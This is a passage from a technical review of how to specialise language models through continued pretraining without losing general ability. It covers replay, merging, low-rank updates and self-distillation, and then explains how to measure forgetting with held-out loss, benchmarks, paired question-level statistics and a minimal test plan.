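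Replay probably helps partly by reducing overfitting. A model goes through 4 million tokens quickly, and DatologyAI's experiments suggest that general text in the same batches counteracts memorisation. Replay stopped helping when three-quarters of the domain text had already appeared in pretraining. On two of the three datasets, introducing domain text early produced gains that replay alone did not.

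Kotha and Liang then tried replay on 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Replay raised accuracy on a Basque common-sense test by 2% after training on 200 million Basque tokens, and improved performance on a web-navigation task by up to 4.5%. They tested the models only on the new tasks, so they did not measure how much general ability the models kept.

#### Choosing what to replay

A fixed share treats all general text alike, although a model may forget some subjects quickly and others hardly at all. The method that gives *Replay on Demand* its title decides at each step which passages to use. It scores them as follows:

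score of a domain passage = current loss − loss of a specialist trained on the domain alone

score of a general passage = current loss − loss of the original model

The first score estimates how much the model can still learn from the passage, and the second measures how much it has forgotten. At each step, the software draws twice as many passages as it needs, half of them general, and trains on the higher-scoring half. The model starts out identical to the original, so every general passage scores zero and domain text fills nearly the whole batch. General passages enter the batch as the model begins to forget, and by the end of the runs they made up 19% to 32% of each batch.

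In the legal experiment, replay averaged 21% of the tokens. Legal loss was 0.967, general loss rose by 0.071 and scores on the general tests fell by 4.9 points. A fixed 20% share did slightly worse, with a drop of 5.5 points, but both figures come from single runs. The clearer advantage is that the method found a good share without a series of trial runs. When the domain was German, it also shifted replay toward the most vulnerable kinds of web text, sampling them up to 2.1 times as often as their share of the replay collection, and sampled mathematics textbooks less often than their share.

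The method needs more computation than ordinary replay. The developer first trains the domain specialist to convergence, and during the main run the model computes its loss on twice as many passages as it trains on. Thede and colleagues reduced the extra computation by using smaller models. A specialist with 4 billion weights worked about as well as a full-size one for a target model with 9 billion. They also recorded the passages that a 4-billion-weight model selected and trained a 35-billion-weight model on the same sequence, with results close to those of 32% fixed replay.

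#### When the original training text is unavailable

Replay works best with text from the model's own pretraining, which few developers release. Thede and colleagues used NVIDIA's general text as a stand-in when they trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on German. Without replay, the 9-billion-weight model's score on the general tests dropped by 10.8 points. The drop was 3.9 points when the stand-in text made up a fixed 32% of the training mix, and 5.2 points when it made up 17%. Replay on Demand did worse than either, with a drop of 6.1 points, and most of the extra drop was in reasoning and mathematics. Its forgetting score measures the model's loss on NVIDIA's text, and that loss can stay low while the model forgets skills it learned from other material.

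Guo and colleagues had a related problem with their preferred recipe, which keeps the original proportions of books, code and other sources but replaces ordinary web pages with medical ones. The recipe worked well for OpenLLaMA, which reached 40.7% on the medical tests after only 20 billion tokens. When they applied it to Llama 3, whose proportions Meta has not published, the model predicted medical text better, but its average score on the medical tests fell slightly.

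#### A biomedical case

Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BioMamba*, measured loss inside and outside biomedicine for five models with 130 million to 2.7 billion weights. The base models use Mamba2, a design that reads long documents more cheaply than the usual attention-based one. The training text was 80% PubMed abstracts, 10% web pages and 10% Wikipedia, about 520 million tokens in all, and each model went through it three times. Yue and colleagues report perplexity, which for running text is

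perplexity = e^(average loss)

so lower is better. The table compares models before and after training.

| Model and training text | PubMed | Wikipedia | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million weights, before | 9.39 | 23.29 | 26.51 |
| 130 million, PubMed only | 8.47 | 24.50 | 27.90 |
| 130 million, 80/10/10 mixture | 8.41 | 18.95 | 26.51 |
| 2.7 billion weights, before | 5.67 | 10.28 | 13.99 |
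| 2.7 billion, 80/10/10 mixture | 5.28 | 8.85 | 13.87 |

Training on PubMed text alone made the smallest model about 5% worse on both kinds of general text. The mixture avoided this loss and kept the full biomedical gain. On six multiple-choice tests outside biomedicine, every model scored within three points of its base model.

Yue and colleagues' own trials cast doubt on their view that the exact balance of the mixture explains their result. Seven other mixtures of the same three sources, some with twice as much Wikipedia, all left Wikipedia perplexity about 2% worse than before training, while the chosen one improved it by 19%. The improvement recurred at all five model sizes, so it is not a fluke of one run, but a real optimum is unlikely to be that sharp, and some other detail of the chosen recipe may be responsible. The protection on web pages is more believable because all eight mixtures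 showed it.

The biomedical gains were modest as well. On a second set of PubMed text, the largest model's perplexity fell by only 0.11. After fine-tuning on medical questions, that model beat a base model fine-tuned the same way by 2.5 points on PubMedQA and tied with it on BioASQ.

### The learning rate

Replay did not protect NVIDIA's smaller model when the learning rate was too high. Singhal and colleagues trained the 30-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens at three learning rates. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and all scores are percentages.

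| Test | Before training | Rate of 1e-5 (0.00001) | Rate of 3e-5 | Rate of 5e-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 79.4 | 78.5 | 76.7 | 76.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.3 | 66.3 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| MATH-500 | 79.7 | 78.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 |

The highest learning rate lowered the mathematics score by 18 points and each knowledge test score by less than three. A developer who checked only MMLU would have seen almost no difference between 3e-5 and 5e-5.

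The lowest learning rate was safest for general ability, but in early runs it also led to smaller coding gains after fine-tuning. NVIDIA chose 5e-5 for the smaller model, favouring coding, and 1e-5 for the larger one, favouring general ability. The larger model's stable scores at 20% replay are therefore partly due to its low learning rate. These figures don't show whether later instruction training would restore the lost mathematics ability.

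Learning rates don't transfer directly between training recipes. Thede and colleagues found 1e-5 best in small trial batches but used a peak of 1.2e-4 for batches of 4.2 million tokens. Training with larger batches averages the gradient over more passages and takes fewer steps, so each step can be larger. BioMamba's peak rates were far lower, from 1.5e-6 for the smallest model to 2e-7 for the largest, which probably helps explain why those models both lost and gained so little.

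Kotha and Liang found that the learning rate schedule matters too. Developers who specialise a released model normally start a new schedule, because pretraining has already lowered the learning rate to almost zero. When Kotha and Liang instead continued one schedule from pretraining into the domain text and lowered the rate only in the last tenth of training, data efficiency rose 2.8 to 9.9 times. Like Wang and colleagues, they ask developers to release a checkpoint from before the final drop in learning rate.

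The same choice arises when a developer fine-tunes a model on examples of domain tasks. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate avoided much of the decline in general ability and left performance on the target task about the same. Some decline remained in certain cases, so they also tried averaging models, low-rank updates, a penalty on large weight changes and a new method that alters how much each token counts in the training loss. The new method gave the best balance between general ability and target-task performance, but none removed the trade-off completely.

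Fine-tuning can also undo the general ability that a developer tried to preserve during continued pretraining. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning lowered general scores by 33.2 points on average. One model improved from 40.6% to 65.0% in mathematics but stopped following instructions about answer format.

### Merging with the original model

Merging repairs a model after training. The simplest form averages each weight of the specialist with the same weight of the original model:

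merged weight = (1 − λ) × original weight + λ × specialist weight

With λ at 0.8, the merged model's weights are 80% from the specialist model and 20% from the original. Merging takes minutes and needs no training text, so a developer can try many values of λ. Most of the work is testing the merged models.

Spherical interpolation treats the two sets of weights as arrows pointing in slightly different directions and moves along the arc between them:

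merged weights = [sin((1 − λ)θ) × original + sin(λθ) × specialist] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the arrows. A plain average cuts across the arc, so the merged weights come out slightly too small. Halfway between the two arrows, spherical interpolation multiplies each by 0.502 if they are 10 degrees apart and by 0.577 if they are 60 degrees apart, while averaging always uses 0.5. A specialist usually stays close to the model it came from, so the choice of formula should often matter less than the choice of λ.

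Thede and colleagues merged their legal specialist, which had trained without replay, with its original by plain averaging.

| λ (weight on the specialist) | Held-out legal loss | Rise in held-out general loss | Fall on general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.225 | 0.038 | 0.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.100 | 0.135 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.013 | 0.256 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.970 | 0.390 | 6.4 |
| 1.0 (no merging) | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |

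Merging with a coefficient of 0.8 halved the drop in general test scores without raising the loss on legal text. With a coefficient of 0.4, the model kept three-quarters of its improvement on legal text and lost only half a point on the general tests, a balance that favored general ability more than any of the replay runs did.

Merging looked almost as good as replay on the multiple-choice tests but much worse on general loss. At equal legal loss, test scores fell 6.4 points for the merged model with λ at 0.8 and 5.5 points for the model with 20% replay. General loss rose by 0.390 in the merged model and by only 0.082 with replay. Multiple-choice tests only require a model to rank a few options, so they can miss a broad decline in how well it predicts text. The loss comparison is somewhat biased towards replay, because the held-out general text came from the same collection as the replay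 text.

Results also differ because merging serves different purposes in different studies. Thede and colleagues merged two models that had not learned to follow instructions. AstroSage and the German medical models were merged with chat models, and much of what they recovered was the ability to answer in a useful form. A value of λ that suits one model may not suit another, as results from the 24-billion-weight German model suggest.

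### Low-rank updates

The extra weights that LoRA trains form a small addition to each chosen weight matrix:

new matrix = original matrix + B × A

The update added to a weight matrix is the product of a tall, narrow matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds 16.8 million weights, a rank-16 update has only about 131,000 trainable numbers, or 0.8% of that total. Training therefore needs less memory, and because the original weights stay intact, an operator can switch off the update and recover the original model exactly.

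But training only a small number of weights does not guarantee a small change in behaviour, because the addition acts on every token that passes through the layer, including those in questions about history or arithmetic. In Marek and colleagues' experiment, LoRA caused more forgetting than ordinary training, and Lin and colleagues count it among the methods that did not remove the trade-off. Guo and colleagues used a cruder restriction, freezing whole layers during medical training. Freezing the top five layers gave 37.6% on the medical tests, about the same as ordinary training at 37.4%, and freezing the bottom five gave 36.5%. The best reason to use low-rank updates is that they take few resources to train and can be reversed.

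### Staying close to the former outputs

Self-distillation restricts the model's predictions rather than which weights can change. The original model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training loss penalises the new model for departing from those probabilities. In Marek and colleagues' experiment, a penalty of this kind preserved Llama 3.2's knowledge.

A penalty on the domain text itself can block learning, as in Mousavi and colleagues' experiments. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mix-CPT*, therefore correct the original model's mistakes first. Suppose the next word in a medical article is "warfarin", and the original model gives "aspirin" a probability of 0.6 and "warfarin" 0.1. Their method swaps the two and leaves every other probability alone. The new model trains towards this corrected list as well as on the usual next-token loss:

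total loss = α × next-token loss + (1 − α) × distance from the corrected list

Mix-CPT also mixes general instructions and their answers, written as plain text, into the domain documents. This joint training is meant to teach the model to use new knowledge as it learns it. Jiang and colleagues tested the combination on the 8-billion-weight base version of Llama 3, using PubMed as the domain text. Scores are percentages.

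| Test | Original | Ordinary continued pretraining | Mix-CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 59.8 | 56.7 | 63.4 |
| Whether two medical questions mean the same | 66.2 | 55.4 | 79.2 |
| Role of each sentence in a medical abstract | 73.6 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 18.0 | 5.9 | 16.6 |
| Coding (MBPP) | 57.9 | 57.0 | 58.0 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 63.2 | 66.2 |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 49.3 | 48.6 | 49.7 |

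Ordinary continued pretraining lowered scores on all three medical tests and all four general tests. Mix-CPT raised two of the medical scores and kept the general ones close to where they started. Its penalty requires an extra pass through the original model for each training passage. Applying the penalty to a random half of the text halved the number of extra passes and lowered the average general score by only 0.2 points.

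Experiments in other domains help to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the penalty. When Qwen2, with 7 billion weights, trained on code, its average across five groups of tests fell from 56.0 to 49.6. Adding the instructions brought the average back to 55.3, and adding the penalty as well brought it to 55.7, so the instructions accounted for nearly all of the recovery. When Llama 3 trained on mathematical text, its average fell from 45.9 to 43.6. Adding the instructions brought it back to 45.9, and adding the penalty as well raised it to 48.0.

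These advantages shrank after the models went through instruction and preference training. For Llama 3, the final Mix-CPT chat models scored between half a point below and 1.4 points above models trained in the usual sequence of stages. Meta's own chat model scored more than six points above all of them. A developer without Meta's fine-tuning data may do better to start from the finished chat model and preserve its abilities than to rebuild its chat skills.

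*Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* addresses the case in which a developer has no general text to replay. The method has two stages. In the first, a copy of the base model becomes a teacher by training on question-and-answer examples from the domain. Part of the loss gives each token a weight:

token weight = (1 − α) + α × (base model's loss on the token / average loss in the answer)

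The teacher therefore learns more from the facts and calculations that the base model gets wrong than from ordinary phrasing. A penalty also keeps its predictions near those of the base model. In the second stage, another copy of the base model, the student, writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. This corrects the student on text it produces itself.

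The table gives results for Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights. The general score averages MMLU, HellaSwag and a set of school science questions.

| Domain | Score | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-specialised teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Domain | 34.2 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| Finance | General | 57.8 | 50.4 | 55.2 |
| Medicine | Domain | 63.2 | 75.8 | 74.2 |
| Medicine | General | 58.1 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
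| Law | Domain | 69.4 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| Law | General | 59.3 | 53.5 | 58.4 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method lost about two points in the domain, recovered about five in general ability, and used 1.7 times the GPU-hours. The base model should have the same general score in every domain, but its three scores differ by up to 1.5 points, which suggests that some of the smaller differences are noise. The general tests are all multiple-choice, so they don't measure instruction following. The method also starts from questions and answers, so it may not work as well on billions of tokens of raw documents.

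### A budget for 10 billion domain tokens

Suppose a hospital group has 10 billion tokens of medical text to train on and wants a 20% replay share. The general text it needs is

general tokens = domain tokens × share / (1 − share) = 10 billion × 0.2 / 0.8 = 2.5 billion

For replayed general text to make up 20% of a run with 10 billion domain tokens, the run needs 2.5 billion general tokens, for a total of 12.5 billion. Adding general text equal to 20% of the domain text would give only 2 billion general tokens, or 16.7% of the run. The number of general tokens needed rises steeply with their share of the run.

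| Replay share | General tokens (billions) | Total tokens (billions) | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 11.1 | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 12.5 | 25% |
| 40% | 6.7 | 16.7 | 67% |
| 50% | 10.0 | 20.0 | 100% |

If the hospital group can afford only 10 billion tokens in total, a 20% share leaves 8 billion for medicine.

Thede and colleagues' legal run with 20% replay is almost exactly this size. It used about 9.9 billion legal tokens, or two passes over the legal collection, and 2.5 billion general ones. On that evidence, the extra 2.5 billion tokens could halve the drop in general test scores without harming domain learning, but a drop of several points could remain. Merging the finished model with the original adds no training tokens and may recover some of that, although Thede and colleagues did not try merging a model trained with replay.

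The group should also set aside tokens for choosing the learning rate. Three trial runs of 1 billion tokens each would bring the total to 15.5 billion. But trials this short may make a sound learning rate look harmful. In Guo and colleagues' medical runs, scores on both medical and common-sense tests fell during the first 5 billion tokens and recovered later, while the model's perplexity on medical text improved throughout. The group can reduce this risk by extending the two most promising trials before it commits the full budget.

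## Which tests can show a loss of general ability

After the training run, the hospital group has to check whether its new model has lost general ability. The answer can depend on the test. For example, NVIDIA's smaller model lost far more in mathematics than on knowledge exams when it was trained at a high learning rate.

### What each kind of test can detect

Held-out loss is the easiest test to run because it needs no prompt or grader. Every token is a measurement, so even small changes show up. Developers should report it separately for web pages, encyclopaedia articles, code and conversations, because a single average can hide a large rise on one of them. Held-out loss can reveal broad damage that multiple-choice tests miss, as it did when Thede and colleagues merged their legal model with the original model. But it is a poor measure of instruction following, and a buyer can't tell from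 a rise of 0.1 which tasks will go wrong.

Domain exams show whether the training achieved its purpose, but they do not measure ability in other fields. They can also overstate the gain, because picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 14 models medical exam questions with and then without answer options, and had another model mark the free-text answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the options. The two largest falls were in Google's MedGemma models, the only medical specialists in the study. All the models faced the same questions, so the possibility that some are hard to answer without options does not easily explain why the specialists' accuracy fell most.

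Broad exams such as MMLU cover many subjects with little compute and can show which subjects a loss is concentrated in. They also test whether a model recognises the right answer, and if the tester only compares the probabilities of the answer letters, they cannot detect a model that repeats itself or ignores the requested format. Models without instruction tuning usually need worked examples to answer in the right form, which rules out some tests. Harmon and colleagues left truthfulness and safety out of comparisons with such models because the examples would have changed the behaviour being measured.

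Reasoning and code tasks are often more sensitive to a loss of general ability, because a long solution fails if any step fails. For example, if a model gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time, it solves about 90% of problems. If its accuracy per step drops to 97%, it solves about 74%. Testers can check code by running it. However, a low score does not show whether the model lost knowledge, reasoning or the tendency to state a clear final answer.

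In instruction-following tests, a program checks whether the model met requirements such as a set format or a word limit. The recent IFBench test has 294 prompts, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs each prompt five times. Instruction-following tests matter most after training on raw documents. They do not measure whether the answers are true.

Judged free-text answers can reveal rambling, mixed languages and poor explanations. HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, and a model grades each reply against criteria written by physicians. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists accuracy, safety, communication and recognising when more context is needed among the qualities assessed. The judge is the weakness of this kind of test. In the German medical study, preference scores levelled off sooner than exam scores, so accuracy needs its own score.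 *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 30 medical tests, used two judge models from different companies for almost all its free-text datasets, to reduce the bias of any one judge.

An organisation's own tests come closest to the work that its model will do. Bloomberg's internal tests, for instance, separated knowledge of stock tickers from ordinary language skill. Private questions are unlikely to be in the base model's training data, although the organisation's domain text may contain copies. These tests are usually small and mostly cover the domain, so a hospital that wants to detect a general loss should add tasks like rewriting a staff notice or fixing a spreadsheet formula.

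### Domain questions and leaked questions

A general test may contain many domain questions. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, count nine medical subjects among MMLU's 57: biology at high school and college level, medicine at college and professional level, medical genetics, clinical knowledge, anatomy, virology and nutrition. Suppose that a medical model gains six points on each of these and loses one point on each of the other 48. If every subject counts equally, the change in its average is

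(9 × 6 − 48 × 1) / 57 = +0.1 points

The model's MMLU score rose slightly even though it got worse in 48 subjects, because gains in subjects from its own domain outweighed the losses. Gains in professional accounting, econometrics and the two high school economics subjects can hide losses in financial models in the same way. Reporting the domain subjects separately and leaving them out of the general score avoids this problem.

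Test questions may also be in the training data. Clinical Camel was trained on about 4,000 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, and the three Med42 models were trained on all the medical exam sets that Jeong and colleagues used. The researchers left those models out of the affected comparisons. This overlap is usually harder to spot, because exam questions circulate on many websites.

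To look for memorised questions, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four. Their accuracy held up on the rest, so memorisation probably does not explain most of their scores. The evidence is indirect, since a model may guess a question from distinctive options or fail to reconstruct one it has seen.

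Leaked test questions can distort the comparison between a specialist model and its base model in both directions. If the domain text contains exam questions, the resulting gain in exam scores will not carry over to real patients. If the base model had memorised answers to a general test, further training may erase some of them, which looks like a loss of ability even if the model reasons as well as before.

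### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Old tests become less useful as models approach the top score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when its best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achieved so far. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. Age and a small number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Private tests were about as saturated as public ones, though only four of the 60 were private. Keeping questions or answers private can still prevent leaks. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its general index and, among other changes, gave 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers.

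The strongest models now score above 90% on MMLU. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that recent reports on models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no MMLU or MATH-500 score. But whether a test is too easy to show a difference depends on the model being tested. *SimGuide* (2026), a study of AI agents that plan around a user's preferences, made the same five comparisons with three models. Its benchmark could show a difference in all five with Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights), in three with GPT-4o and in only two with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A hospital is more likely to specialise a model like Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. That model scored 65.9% on MMLU before its biomedical training in the Mix-CPT experiments, so its score had plenty of room to rise or fall.

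The table shows some tests that still separated models in 2026. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Content | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 very hard questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning | 68 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 37 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 research tasks at a computer's command line | 63 (GPT-6 Astra) | 13 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
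| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to real software projects | 46 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 28 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
| MedXpertQA | Expert-level medical questions | about 29 (average of large open models) | about 15 (average of very small ones) |
| MedConceptsQA, easy set | Medical codes | 94.5 (average of large open models) | 41.4 (average of very small ones) |
| MedBullets | 303 clinical cases for exam preparation | 89.1 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 57.4 (weakest of 14 models) |
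| MedQA | 1,273 US licensing questions | 94.7 (Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna) | 67.5 (weakest of 14 models) |

The first three tests come from Artificial Analysis, the next two from Warner and colleagues, and the last two from Nananukul and Kejriwal. MedQA still separates small models from large ones but no longer separates the best models from one another. PubMedQA separates models even less well, since all 14 models scored between 74.8% and 81.6% on its 500 questions.

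The hardest tests are poor at showing whether a small model has lost general ability through specialisation. Most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis ran on Terminal-Bench-Science scored below 10%, and a model that solves almost nothing before specialisation has little room to score lower afterwards. A sensible rule of thumb is to choose tests on which the base model scores between about 30% and 80%, and well above guessing. For a model with 7 billion weights, these still include MMLU and MMLU-Pro; Qwen2.5 scored 42.9% on MMLU-Pro. In medicine, the models in *Medmarks* averaged 44% on MedCalc-Bench, which tests clinical calculations.

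For finance, the nearest equivalents are tests of office work. AutomationBench-AA has 657 private tasks in business software, with finance as one of its six areas, and the best model scored 78%. A model gets no credit for a task if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. In GDP.pdf, models answer questions about long professional documents, and the best model met every requirement in only 33% of attempts. Neither test focuses on company filings or markets. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes weighting each existing test by how well it separates recent top scorers, so that saturated tests drop out. A bank could apply the same rule to the models it is considering.

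Developers can also get more information from an easy test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses simple questions in groups of four related versions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeats and versions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) instead uses a judge model to compare how models reach correct answers to easy problems, one pair of solutions at a time. The judge's verdicts predicted ability on harder problems with 5.3 times less error than assuming that each new model matched the average of earlier ones. The method underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, so it might also be inaccurate for a specialist model that works in an unusual way.

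### Prompts and graders

Prompt choices alone can turn an apparent win into a loss, so Jeong and colleagues tuned prompts for each model separately. Grading software can also distort scores. Warner and colleagues noticed early on that theirs marked correct answers wrong when models didn't follow the requested format, which happened most often with small and medically fine-tuned models. They rewrote the software to accept the option's letter, its full text or both.

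With the new grader, medical models mostly did better than the general models they came from, whereas Jeong and colleagues had found little or no gain. The six medical models in *Medmarks* are newer, so the change of grader cannot explain the whole difference, but a strict grader could have hidden part of the medical models' advantage.

A lenient grader can miss a model's failure to follow instructions. If a clinic's software expects a single letter, a paragraph containing the right answer is still a failure. Grading the answers both strictly and leniently separates this problem from lost knowledge, because a model that does worse only under strict grading has probably kept its knowledge but lost some of its ability to follow instructions. Warner and colleagues also found that smaller models were more sensitive to the order of the options, so the tester should give both models the options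 in the same shuffled order.

### Why an average can hide a loss

A model can forget some answers and learn others while its average score stays the same. Harmon and colleagues argue that such exchanges are not neutral, because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They compare each question before and after training:

F = questions right before and wrong after / all questions

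G = questions wrong before and right after / all questions

The average changes by G − F, so gains (G) can offset forgetting (F). For Qwen's coding model with 7 billion weights, the change in the average suggested little forgetting, but F was moderate.

Some of these changes are luck. With k answer options and accuracy a_pre before and a_post after, Harmon and colleagues estimate the chance part of F as

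chance part of F = (1 − a_pre)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_post)

The first factor estimates how many questions the model got right by guessing. With four options, a guess fails three times in four, so if the model got 30% wrong, it guessed on 40% of the questions and guessed correctly on 10%. The second factor is the share of questions it gets wrong afterwards.

Suppose that accuracy is 70% both before and after training, but 8% of answers change from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. Chance explains 0.3/3 × 0.3 = 3% of answers becoming wrong, so the remaining 5% are true forgetting, even though average accuracy is unchanged. The model actually knew about 60% of the answers at the start, so it has lost one-twelfth of what it knew.

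The correction assumes that a model guesses evenly among all the options when it does not know the answer. It also assumes that luck before training is independent of the result afterwards, which is doubtful because the model is likely to be guessing at many of the same questions both times. In this example, if it guessed afresh on the same 40% of questions, chance alone would change 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 7.5% of answers from right to wrong, almost the whole loss. If it repeated its old guesses, chance would change none. A developer can measure this noise by running the unchanged base model twice, with different random choices or worked examples, and counting how many answers change.

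Even a real F may include answers that the model has retained but fails to produce, so someone should read a sample of the answers counted as lost.

### How many questions are enough

The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if the test had drawn a different set of questions. When both models answer the same n questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

standard error = √((F + G − (G − F)²) / n)

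Suppose that after domain-specific pretraining, a model gets 6% of a test's questions wrong that it used to get right, and 5% right that it used to get wrong, so its accuracy falls by one point. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of this change is about 1.05 points, as large as the drop. On MMLU's 14,042 questions it is 0.28 points, so the same drop is clear evidence of a loss.

Comparing answers question by question makes the test much more precise. Akhtar and colleagues had only published scores, so they used a formula for two separate scores. For scores of 70% and 69% on all 1,000 questions, the standard version of that formula gives a standard error of 2.06 points, nearly twice that of the paired comparison. A test using this formula would need almost four times as many questions to be as precise as the paired comparison.

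With these rates, a one-point drop reaches significance at the usual 95% level on a test of about 4,200 questions. A test of that size would still miss a true one-point loss about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 8,600 questions.

MMLU scores for single subjects are much less certain than the overall score. An average subject has about 246 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2.1 points. Across 57 subjects, about three would show a significant change at the 95% level by chance, even if the model's ability had not changed. A fall across several related subjects is better evidence of a real loss than a large fall in one.

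### A minimal test plan

A team specialising a model with about 7 billion weights could proceed as follows.

1. Before training, choose the tests and decide how large a loss is acceptable. Save the base model's answer to every question. If the budget allows, train a matched general model too.
2. Search the domain text for the test questions and delete any matches.
3. Measure held-out loss on domain text, web pages, encyclopaedia articles, code and conversations at every checkpoint.
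4. Run MMLU without its domain subjects. For medicine, this leaves about 12,000 questions. Report the domain subjects separately, alongside an exam from the field with the answer options hidden.
5. Add several hundred mathematics and coding problems and a test of instruction following. These are the abilities most likely to fall while exam scores hold steady.
6. Collect about 200 of the organisation's own tasks, half of them outside the field. Have two judge models compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and have staff check a sample for accuracy.
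7. Run the base model twice on everything, to see how many answers change without any training.
8. Report the answers lost and gained for each group of subjects, with standard errors, and read at least 50 of the lost answers.
9. Keep half the questions unused until the end. A team that chooses its learning rate, checkpoint and merging ratio on one set of questions will get a flattering score on that set.

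With 200 tasks and the same rates of lost and gained answers, the standard error is about 2.3 points. The organisation's own tasks can therefore reveal a serious failure, but only the large exams and held-out loss can measure a small decline.
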